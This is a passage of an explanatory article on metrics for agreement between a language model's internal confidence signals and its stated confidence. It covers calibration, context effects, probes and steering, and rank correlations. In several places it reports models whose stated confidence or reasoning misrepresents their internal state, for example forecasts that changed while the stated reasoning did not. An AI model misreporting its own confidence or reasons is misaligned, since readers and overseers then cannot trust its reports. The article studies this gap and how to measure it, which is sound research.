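# Choosing metrics for agreement between a language model's internal signals and what it says about itself

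## What is compared, and what agreement can mean

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step a probability for every token that could come next. The text can include statements about the model itself, such as "90% sure" after an answer, a hedge like "I think", or a list of reasons for a choice. Most users see only this text, but researchers can also look at the token probabilities, the numbers inside the network, or the answers the model gives when asked the same question twenty times. Whether the text agrees with this other evidence depends partly on what "agree" means.

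The probability a model gives an answer can differ from the certainty it states, in either direction. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and then asked it how certain each answer was. When asked where to find white mice, the model chose "laboratory" with a probability of 1.00 and a stated certainty of 1.00. When asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with a probability of 0.99 but a stated certainty of 0.20. When asked where a cavity would worry you, it chose "teeth" with a probability of 0.69 but a stated certainty of 1.00.

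For each answer, a study of this kind can record the model's statement about it, an internal signal, and whether the answer was correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require all three to refer to the same answer to the same question. A researcher can easily break this rule by looking up the probability of the answer in the answer key when the model gave a different one, which compares a statement about one answer with the probability of another. In one of their set-ups, this swap lowered the average token score by 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1.

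### The statement

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model reports in its output, as a number or a word. Kim and Kang prompted for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for a score from 0 to 10 and divided it by ten. Kumar and colleagues offered six phrases and gave each a value, so the 0.20 above stands for the phrase "not certain". They chose the spacing of those values, which affects metrics that compare values but not metrics that compare only order.

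Most answers don't include a numerical confidence, but a reader can still judge how certain they sound. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) calls this decisiveness and defines it as the probability a reader would give to a claim from the wording of the response alone. In practice, a second language model, the judge, estimates this probability. The paper's prompt for the judge includes examples in which a claim that opens with "I think" gets 0.8, and an answer that offers two television episodes as alternatives gets 0.5 for each.

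So measuring decisiveness introduces its own error. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's scores generally agreed with human ratings of hedging phrases. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on 300 hedged answers and found that the 2024 scoring set-up had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.210, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper's own best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.665. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.884 on short texts with a newer judge. If nobody has checked a study's judge against human ratings, some of the disagreement the study finds may come from the judge's errors.

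### The internal signal

An internal signal is any measure of the model's state or output distribution used as a proxy for what the model "believes". There are several such signals, and they measure different things.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single letter. For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score lower merely for being long. Token confidence depends on wording as well as content. If a model splits its probability between "Bill Clinton" and "she married Bill", neither wording gets a high score, although the two answers agree.

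Sampling consistency gets around this by comparing meanings. The researcher asks the question again, often ten or twenty times, and measures the share of new answers that agree with the original. Yona and colleagues drew 20 new answers and counted each one as agreeing if it did not contradict the original. For Barack Obama's date of birth, "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961" but not with "1962". The researcher also has to choose the test for agreement. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" do not contradict each other, but they are not equivalent, so requiring equivalence would make the same model look less confident.

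Semantic entropy depends on how all the samples are distributed across meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) computes it in three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, and it grows as probability spreads over more meanings. If seven of ten equally weighted samples give 1961 and the other three all give 1962, the entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If the other three give three different years, it is 0.94. Sampling consistency is 0.7 in both cases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies such measures to confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Because high entropy means low confidence and entropy can exceed 1, Zhang and colleagues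 reversed its sign and tested only whether the result rose and fell with stated confidence.

A probe reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. A simple probe averages the activations over all the tokens of a response, multiplies each entry of the average by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are learned from labelled examples, so the labels determine what the probe measures. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on whether a model's forecasts of real events were correct. The probes' probabilities fitted the outcomes much better than the model's stated confidence did. The probes therefore estimate correctness well, but this is not quite the same as reading what the model "believes".

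Probes trained on different labels can pick up different signals. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), some probes predicted a model's accuracy and others its stated confidence, using almost perpendicular directions in the activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a confidence score from token probabilities, and the two predictions were largely independent. This suggests that each score captures only part of a richer internal signal. The same activations were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

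### Faithful and factual calibration

A study can compare any two of three quantities: the model's statement, its internal signal, and the correctness of its answer. Faithful calibration compares the statement with the internal signal, and factual calibration compares the statement with correctness. Comparing the internal signal with correctness tests only the signal. Papers use these names inconsistently. The factual measures in *MetaFaith* use internal confidence rather than the wording of the answer, while Zhang and colleagues reserve "calibration" for any comparison with correctness. Readers therefore need to check which two quantities a study compared before interpreting its results.

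A model can report its internal confidence accurately while being poorly calibrated to the facts, and vice versa. Yona and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has learned from conspiracy channels and has high internal confidence in a false claim. If it states the claim firmly, it reports its confidence accurately but misinforms the reader. If it hedges to match its actual chance of being right, it is well calibrated but misreports its confidence.

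Something like the firm version occurs in practice. Gani and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and it got 6% of them right. The decisiveness of its reasoning averaged 0.68, and three different internal signals averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. These confidence figures describe steps of reasoning while the accuracy describes final answers, and averages this close can still hide mismatches on single steps, but neither limitation explains the large gap between a decisiveness of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.06.

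A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a score that is 0.6 for every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. Because this score is constant, it also does not depend on the model's internal signal.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner contrast between real models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They compared GPT-5 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they had trained to report its confidence faithfully. Internal confidence matched correctness equally well in both models, with a Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome) of 0.19 for each. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with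 a prompt meant to elicit faithful hedging, and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Work on one kind of calibration can damage the other, but it doesn't always. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested three methods for factual calibration on four models and four datasets. Two of the methods cut faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The third, temperature scaling, which rescales the model's probabilities, changed the scores by less than 0.1. For each of 16 models, they also correlated faithfulness with two measures of factual error, and half of the 32 correlations were smaller than 0.25 in absolute value. Oddly, among the exceptions, the four Tulu 3 models were more faithful on the datasets where their internal confidence fitted the facts worse.

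Someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer needs factual calibration, while someone checking whether the model reports its own state honestly needs faithful calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithfulness is more attainable because it requires only quantities that already exist inside the model. Eliminating confident errors requires a signal that separates true claims from false ones, which current signals do imperfectly. Their argument seems right, but a faithful statement gives the reader no more information about the world than the internal signal behind it does.

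### Four senses of agreement

Either comparison still leaves open what counts as a match. The metrics fall into four families:

- Same order: rank correlation is high when the answers with higher stated confidence are also the answers with a higher internal signal.
- Same values: average gaps and calibration error are small when the two numbers are close, either answer by answer or on average within groups of answers.
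- Separation of two groups: AUROC is high when one group, usually the correct answers, tends to have higher confidence than the other.
- Agreement at each level of the internal signal: conditional measures such as cMFG are high when statement and signal are close at low, middling and high internal confidence alike, however rarely the model reaches some of those levels.

These senses of agreement can give different results on the same data. Zhang and colleagues point out that correlation can be high while every stated number is too large, and that the distance between two scores can be small only because both fall in the same narrow range. Some senses also don't suit every pair. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 can't usefully be called "close" to its correctness. It can only match a success rate over a group of answers. Semantic entropy has a different scale,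 so we can compare its order but not its values directly.

For stated reasons, the comparison is between two yes-or-no facts, whether an item in the prompt changed the answer and whether the stated reasoning credits that item. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a forecasting model and checked both the forecast and the reasoning. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Agreement is measured by counting such cases. Constant behavior can mislead here too, since a model that credited every item in its prompt would never fail to credit the one that mattered.

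### Ten answers and three speakers

To illustrate the differences, this invented example lists a model's ten answers from lowest to highest internal confidence. The internal signal could be token confidence or sampling consistency. Speakers A, B and C are three ways the model might state its confidence in the same answers.

| Answer | Internal confidence | Correct | A states | B states | C states |
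|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | no | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | no | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.92 | yes | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.94 | no | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.96 | yes | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.98 | yes | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | yes | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
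| Mean | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Internal confidence averages 0.82 but accuracy is 0.60, so the internal signal is overconfident, and a perfectly faithful speaker would be too. Speaker A always states the internal value minus 0.30. B and C are constant speakers. Each states a fixed number for every answer, which gives no information about which answers deserve more trust.

Which of the three agrees best depends on what is compared and how. A keeps the ten answers in exactly the order of the internal signal, but every one of its numbers differs from that signal by 0.30. B is within 0.05 of the internal value on six of the ten answers but misses the lowest by 0.60. C matches the accuracy exactly. Although A's numbers are far from the internal signal, their average is closer to the accuracy than a perfectly faithful speaker's would be.

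## Fixing the internal signal before measuring agreement

The table of ten answers gave each answer a single internal confidence, but a researcher has to decide where to read that signal. Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the same answer has a different token score after every prompt that could lead to it. A probe's reading also changes as the conversation goes on. The choice of where to read the signal can reverse a study's conclusion even if the metric stays the same.

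### One answer, three contexts

Kim and Kang measured the effect on token confidence. They put questions from four datasets to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions). This gave 20 pairings of model and dataset, with about 980 answers in each. For every answer, they kept the wording, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed. They changed only the context in which they read the token score:

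- In the bare context, the user's message contains only the question and the word "Answer:".
- In the answer slot, the words are the same, but "Answer:" opens the model's reply.
- In the guess slot, the user's message is the full prompt that produced the answer, including its request for a probability, and "Guess:" opens the reply.

| Context | Mean token score | AUROC of token score | AUROC of stated confidence |
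|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On average, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than a token score read in the bare context, but worse than a token score read in the guess slot.

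Kim and Kang then computed the gap between the two signals' scores on each metric. Moving from the bare context to the guess slot shifted this gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE (the average difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins) and 0.189 in AUROC. These shifts were about as large as the gap itself, which averaged 0.304 and 0.145 in the bare context. The shift's 95% interval excluded zero in 19 of the 20 pairings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. Which signal scored better changed in 8 pairings under each metric, counting only changes that the intervals supported. Counting all changes raises the AUROC total to 13.

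Both of these metrics compare a signal with correctness, but the context in which the signal is measured also changes its direct agreement with the models' statements. The models stated an average confidence of 0.913 for their correct answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones, so their overall average lies between the two. That average is about 0.7 above the mean token score in the bare context, but less than 0.2 above it in the guess slot. A study of faithfulness could therefore report a large or a modest mismatch for the same statements.

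The effect also appeared in four larger models, of 14 to 72 billion parameters, where the average ECE shift was between 0.306 and 0.359. The ECE shift was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. For four of the five models it was 0.057 or less on each dataset, although Qwen3.5-9B still shifted by 0.148 and 0.343. The multiple-choice version of the bare prompt already told the model to reply with one letter, so the longer prompt had less to change.

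### Rescaling and reordering

A change in ECE could come from rescaling alone. If a new context doubled every token score, the scores would move closer to the accuracy or further from it, but the answers would stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so any rescaling that preserves it leaves AUROC unchanged. In the ten-answer example, answer 3 is correct with an internal confidence of 0.75, and answer 4 is wrong with 0.85. Answer 4 still ranks higher if we subtract 0.30 from both or square both.

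When the labels stay fixed and AUROC rises from 0.568 to 0.757, some correct answers must have moved up in the ranking relative to wrong ones. The net gain is about 19 in every 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, counting ties as half. The shift was in the same direction in all 20 pairings.

Kim and Kang also recalibrated the scores within each context by fitting a non-decreasing map from token score to probability of being correct. After this correction, the mean squared error was still 0.196 in the bare context, compared with 0.170 in the guess slot. Applying the map from one context to scores from the other raised the error by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. Anyone setting a threshold for withholding uncertain answers should therefore set it with the prompt they will use.

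The models generated their answers in the guess slot, and because greedy decoding picks high-probability tokens, those answers score higher there. This doesn't explain why token AUROC is higher in the guess slot than in the bare context. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using a prompt that asked for a short answer and no probability. The two answers had almost the same mean score in the bare context, but in the guess slot the answer generated there scored 0.187 higher. For the second set of answers, token AUROC was still higher in the guess slot (0.730) than in the bare context (0.573), although the models had generated them in neither. It was highest (0.775) in the prompt used to generate them.

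### Which words matter

The answer slot and the guess slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed the prompt one step at a time. With only the question and "Answer:" at the start of the reply, token AUROC was 0.549. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised it to 0.611. Adding the instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719, and adding the rest of the output template raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability left it almost unchanged, at 0.757.

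The size of each step depends on the order of the edits. With "Answer:" in place throughout, the short-answer instruction added 0.173 instead of 0.109, and the probability request subtracted 0.033. The instruction made the largest difference in both orders, probably because the bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A model that would write a full sentence gives a low probability to a reply that starts with a name, even if its sentence would have contained the same name. The low score then reflects the form of the answer as well as any doubt about its content.

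Asking for a probability raised the token score from 0.663 to 0.732 in the last step. This change would be a problem for a study that compares values rather than order. Reporting only that the prompt "did not ask for confidence" is not enough, because the rest of the instruction matters more.

### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence or an internal signal is more reliable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the internal signal. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers consistently outperformed stated confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni et al., 2024) found that the probabilistic signal did better on less common questions.

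Kim and Kang's review of these studies' methods shows that the studies compared different things. Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from the models, so they estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples, apparently without requesting confidence in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues also used sampling, but requested an answer and a confidence together. Ni and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, using a prompt in which they also told the model to say whether it was certain.

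The internal signal outperformed the model's self-report in the two studies that measured it under a prompt requesting confidence, and did worse in the study that apparently did not. The difference between the guess slot and the bare context may partly explain this. But the studies also used different models and questions, and Kim and Kang did not test how the prompt affects sampling. Their ablation also suggests that something other than the confidence request improved the ranking. It is safer to conclude that the three results do not contradict one another, because "internal confidence" meant something different in each study.

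Readers cannot always check this from the published paper. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published comparisons and found that, for four of the methods, the paper did not fully state the prompt and the position of the answer.

### What a study should report

The table below gives the main measurement choices, what Kim and Kang recommend reporting, and how much each choice changed the gap between the two signals. In cells with two figures, the first is for token scores read in the bare context and the second is for the guess slot.

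| Choice | What to report | Shift in ECE gap | Shift in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading context | Full prompt with chat template, and where the answer starts | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Rule for correctness | The rule and the answer format | 0.181; 0.005 | 0.033; 0.027 |
| Answer scored | Whether score and label both use the model's own answer | 0.054; 0.224 | 0.061; 0.093 |
| Combining token probabilities | The formula | 0.054; 0.060 | 0.070; 0.026 |
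| ECE estimator | The estimator and its bins | 0.005–0.027; 0.004–0.010 | Does not apply |

The choice of estimator mattered least here, although it gets a lot of attention in work on calibration. Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three estimators that need no fixed bins, and also varied the number of bins from 5 to 50. The number of flips between contexts stayed at 8 or 9 throughout.

The rule for correctness greatly affected how the token score compared with stated confidence in the bare context, but hardly affected the comparison in the guess slot. Requiring an exact match with the answer key lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on the three datasets where the rule was usable. In the bare context, the token score was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the stricter rule generally moved accuracy closer to the token score and further from stated confidence.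 In the guess slot, both were too high, and the stricter rule made both look worse by a similar amount.

Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer can also make the token score look better than it is. In the guess slot, this raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference answer has a high probability mainly when the model gave that answer itself. Computing this score requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used as a confidence signal when the answer is unknown.

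The checklist also includes the prompt and decoding method that produced the answers, AUROC alongside ECE, and intervals for both signals computed on the same resampled answers. Researchers should conclude that one signal is better in both contexts, or that the better signal differs between them, only if the intervals support that conclusion.

When a model rates an answer it didn't produce, the study should report the answer's source and exact wording, since stated confidence is sensitive to both. On TriviaQA, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative name in the answer key. That difference was enough to change whether the correct answer got slightly more or slightly less confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

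No context is neutral, so the choice of context has to depend on how the signal will be used. When a model is deciding whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. This also makes sense for testing faithfulness, because the statement and the signal then come from the same situation.

### Reading the signal before the question

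A probe has a similar problem, because the question that elicits a self-report also changes the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, measured this effect for four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, for a total of 32 model-state pairs. To build the wellbeing probe, for example, they told a model to answer neutral questions happily or sadly and found the direction that separated the two sets of activations.

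Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now", from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question. Since the most likely digit barely varied, they averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

The probe was read over the reply that came before the question, and again at the token where the model starts its answer. In the pairs with a significant positive association, the first reading explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating and the second explained 13.6%. These are averages over 13 pairs for the first reading and 19 for the second, and selecting only significant pairs inflates both. Over all 32 pairs, the figures were 1.0% and 8.4%.

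Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's reading after the question with its reading at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations of the undisturbed readings. A question about the length of the last response shifted the wellbeing probe's reading by 2.85 standard deviations on average, and the question about happiness shifted it by 2.81. Both shifts were in the same direction, so they seem to come mostly from the request for a rating, whatever its subject.

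The link between the wellbeing probe and the happiness rating still depended on which question came before the probe reading. A one-standard-deviation difference in the probe went with a difference of 0.33 standard deviations in the rating when the researchers read the probe after the happiness question, but only 0.07 when they read it after the question about length. The rating therefore follows a state that its own question helped to produce. This is partly to be expected, because the model computes the rating from the activations at the same token where the researchers read the probe after the happiness question.

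Martorell and Bianchi tested two simpler explanations for the weak association between the rating and the earlier reading. The first is that the earlier reading averages a whole reply, while the reading after the question uses a single token. But a single token at the start of that reply was also only weakly associated with the rating. The second is that the question asks about "right now", so the model might be correctly reporting its state at that moment. Asking instead how it felt while writing its last response raised the association with the earlier state by at most 0.05.

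These findings reverse the conclusion of the paper's first version. In March 2026, Martorell and Bianchi reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between rating and probe in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and concluded that numerical self-reports track internal states. In that version they also read the probe before the question, so the timing of the reading alone can't explain the change. For the October revision, they used more models and conversations, built the probes differently and removed trends shared across turns. Such trends can raise or lower the measured correlation. Over ten turns, for example, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

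Asking a model for a self-report may disturb the internal signal less when the report is about confidence. Martorell and Bianchi cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that removing the confidence request from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models. Kim and Kang's ablation also showed little change in the order of the values, but a larger change in their level. Researchers can check for this effect by measuring the signal with and without the request before relying on either value.

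### What steering adds

Steering tests whether the rating depends on the state, which a correlation alone does not show. It adds a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. When Martorell and Bianchi steered during both the conversation and the rating, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. Going from negative to positive steering raised the wellbeing rating by 2.1 points on average and the other three ratings by about 1 point.

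Any large disturbance might move a rating, so they also steered two Llama models along 20 random directions of the same size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe moved the interest, focus and impulsivity ratings more than any random direction did, but seven random directions moved the wellbeing rating more than the probe did. In the 1-billion-parameter model, only the wellbeing rating moved more with the probe than with the random directions.

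In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering only the text before the question moved the interest rating by 0.02 points, while steering from the question onward moved it by 0.64. Wellbeing and impulsivity followed the same pattern. Focus was a partial exception, moving 0.81 points with the earlier steering and 1.86 with the later. Steering the last reply shifted the probe's reading there by 9 to 16 standard deviations, so weak steering doesn't explain the smaller effects. The rating therefore does depend on activations along the probe's direction, but mostly on those present while the model reads the question and answers it. Steering the whole conversation would have hidden this difference, which gives little support to the idea that the model is reporting how it "felt" before the question.

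### Comparing with other concepts' probes

Even if a happiness rating correlates with a well-timed reading of the wellbeing probe, it might correlate just as well with the interest probe, and then it would not be specifically a report of wellbeing. Martorell and Bianchi therefore compared each rating with readings of all four probes taken after the question. The probe for the rating's own concept had the strongest association in only 9 of the 32 pairs, while choosing a probe at random would give 8 on average.

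In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.43 with the interest probe, but only 0.03 with the focus probe. A researcher who built only a wellbeing probe and asked only about focus could have found a strong association and misread it. A more sensitive test compared the size of each rating's association with its own probe to the size of its largest association with any other probe. It found a slight tendency for ratings to track the right concept, beyond what shuffling the probes produced.

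Similarity between the probes explains little of this. The angles between their directions accounted for 3% of the variation in how strongly ratings followed other concepts' probes, and correlations between the probes' scores accounted for 11%. Wellbeing and focus ratings correlated at 0.42, but scores from the matching probes, read before the question, correlated at −0.05. The models may have been giving a general favourable or unfavourable rating regardless of which state the question named.

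The same control would help in studies of confidence. A researcher who finds that stated confidence correlates with the output of a correctness probe could also test probes for the topic or formality of the answer. If these probes predict stated confidence equally well, the correlation is not good evidence that the model is reporting how likely it is to be right.

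## Comparing order: rank correlation

The least demanding test of agreement is whether the chosen internal signal ranks answers in the same order as the model's stated confidence. A correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The four common coefficients differ most in how they treat ties, which matters because models tend to repeat the same few confidence values.

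### Four coefficients

Pearson's r compares values by dividing the covariance of the two scores by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. One extreme point can dominate it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one distant point to a small, noisy data set and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall's tau.

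Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Tied answers share the average of the ranks they occupy, so if the four lowest answers tie, each gets rank 2.5. Many papers print a shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. *RedactionBench* (2026) notes that the shortcut requires that neither score has ties. If the internal signal has no ties, the shortcut gives a score of exactly 0.5 to any model that reports the same value for every answer.

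Kendall's tau-b and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma use pairs of answers. P is the number of pairs that stated confidence and the internal signal rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. S is the number of pairs tied only in stated confidence, and I is the number tied only in the internal signal.

- gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)
- tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + S)(P + Q + I))

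Gamma leaves out every tied pair. Tau-b leaves out only pairs tied in both scores, and a tie in just one score pulls tau-b towards zero.

We can see the difference by adding a speaker D to the running example. D states 0.80 for the first four answers and 0.95 for the other six. Of the 45 pairs, D puts 24 in the right order, ties 21 and reverses none, so gamma is 24/24 = 1, while tau-b is 24/√(45 × 24) ≈ 0.73.

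| Coefficient | Treatment of ties | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | None needed | 1.00 | undefined | 0.79 |
| Spearman's rho | Average rank | 1.00 | undefined | 0.85 |
| Kendall's tau-b | One-sided ties lower the score | 1.00 | undefined | 0.73 |
| Gamma | Leaves ties out | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |

Gamma measures whether the order is right when the model states two different numbers. Tau-b also depends on how often the model does so. A gamma score means little without the number of pairs it is based on, since a model that ranked answer 1 correctly against the others but tied all the others would also score 1.00, from 9 of the 45 pairs. Gamma is also easy to inflate. Deutsch and colleagues note that turning a wrongly ordered pair into a tie raises a coefficient of this form.

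### When order is enough

Like AUROC, the three rank measures stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order. Speaker A scores 1.00 even though every statement is 0.30 too low, and would still score 1.00 if every number were halved. This helps when the scale is arbitrary, as with the values that Kumar and colleagues assigned to their six certainty phrases.

The order of the scores is enough to decide what to check first. A reviewer with time for fifty answers needs the fifty least certain ones, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which ones those are. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) uses Spearman correlation to compare a measure of 47 test questions across two groups of students, because the measure is meant to rank questions for triage.

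Matching order is not enough when a system uses a fixed threshold or a reader takes "70%" to mean a probability. For example, a rule that withholds answers with confidence below 0.65 would keep eight of the ten answers if it used internal confidence, but only three if it used A's statements.

### Constant speakers

For B and C, all four formulas divide zero by zero. Software usually returns a missing value, and researchers who average over tasks have to decide how to handle it. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.40 on each of four tasks, and on six others it always states the same number. Dropping those six tasks gives an average of 0.40, while scoring them as zero gives 0.16. Dropping them rewards the model for stating a constant on tasks where it would have done badly.

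Deutsch and colleagues found this bias in a comparison of automatic metrics for translation quality. They correlated each metric's scores with human scores across different systems' translations of the same source sentence, then averaged the tau-b values over sentences. MaTESe, a metric with few distinct scores, averaged 0.281, and Metric-X averaged 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only the 773 sentences where its correlation was defined, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296. Rounding Metric-X's scores to a few levels also raised its average substantially, because difficult sentences dropped out.

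Scoring every undefined case as zero also penalizes constant scores when the human scores hardly vary. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) mostly avoid this problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, which asks models to predict their own behavior. They score a constant prediction as zero, but drop cases in which the measured behavior is too noisy or nearly constant. This filter doesn't depend on the predictions, so no prediction method can gain from it. The equivalent for confidence is to score constant stated confidence as zero, drop tasks where the internal signal barely varies, and report the number of each.

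A study that has to drop cases should at least compare scores on the same remaining ones. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested whether models' ratings of texts agree better when both models report high confidence. The correlation could be computed for eleven of the thirteen rated qualities, and the average Spearman correlation over those eleven fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

Deutsch and colleagues' solution is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the two scores either put in the same order or both tie. It is never undefined, but a model can score well on it by giving the same self-report every time. In their English–German data, 53% of pairs had tied human scores, so a metric that always gave the same score got 0.534. The best metric got only 0.605, even after they had tuned how small a difference should count as a tie. Sampling consistency carries the same risk, because many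 questions may tie when all their samples agree. A study that uses pairwise accuracy should therefore report the score for a constant self-report next to the model's.

### Few distinct values

Ties also limit how high a correlation can go. D sorts the answers perfectly into two groups, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.85. The limit is lower when the split is less even. If a model states one number for 90% of its answers and a lower number for the 10% with the lowest internal signal, Spearman is about 0.52 and tau-b about 0.42. A score of 0.45 could be close to the best possible for that model, but mediocre for one that uses fifty different numbers. Researchers can compute the limit by sorting the stated values into the order of the internal signal and correlating again.

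Such concentration is common. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), a single value made up 39% to 56% of each model's confidence ratings.

When two sources give yes-or-no answers, the correlation between them can be low just because one says "yes" more often than the other. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) makes this point about comparing models with one another. Suppose two models agree perfectly on which questions are harder, but one says it can answer 90% of them and the other only 10%. The ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.11. The paper instead uses the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each answer depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. This removes the effect of the different thresholds if the assumption about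 the scores is reasonable.

### Narrow ranges and noise

A narrow range in the internal signal lowers the correlation even when the model's statements are just as accurate. Suppose stated confidence equals internal confidence plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If internal confidence has a standard deviation of 0.20, the Pearson correlation is 0.89. If that standard deviation is only 0.05, as it might be on an easy task, the correlation is 0.45.

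Zhang and colleagues found lower correlation where stated confidence varied less. On their scale from 0 to 10, stated confidence had a standard deviation of 1.23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 in its Qwen3 successor. The average correlation with token confidence fell from 0.34 to 0.22 between the two generations. When both examples in a prompt showed the same confidence score, the models' own scores also varied less and tracked the internal signal less well.

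A correlation can still be detectable when the range is narrow. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.7 points out of 100, but it was significantly higher when the model was wrong.

Noise also limits how high a correlation can be. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a model's confidence ratings for the same question and answer on two runs. If both ratings are equally noisy, even a perfect measure of whatever stable confidence lies behind them would correlate with a single rating at only about 0.79 (the square root of 0.63). Blandfort and Pawar estimate this noise ceiling for each model and test, and report correlations as a fraction of it. Sampling consistency needs a similar correction, since a share estimated from ten samples is also uncertain.

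### Pooling tasks and models

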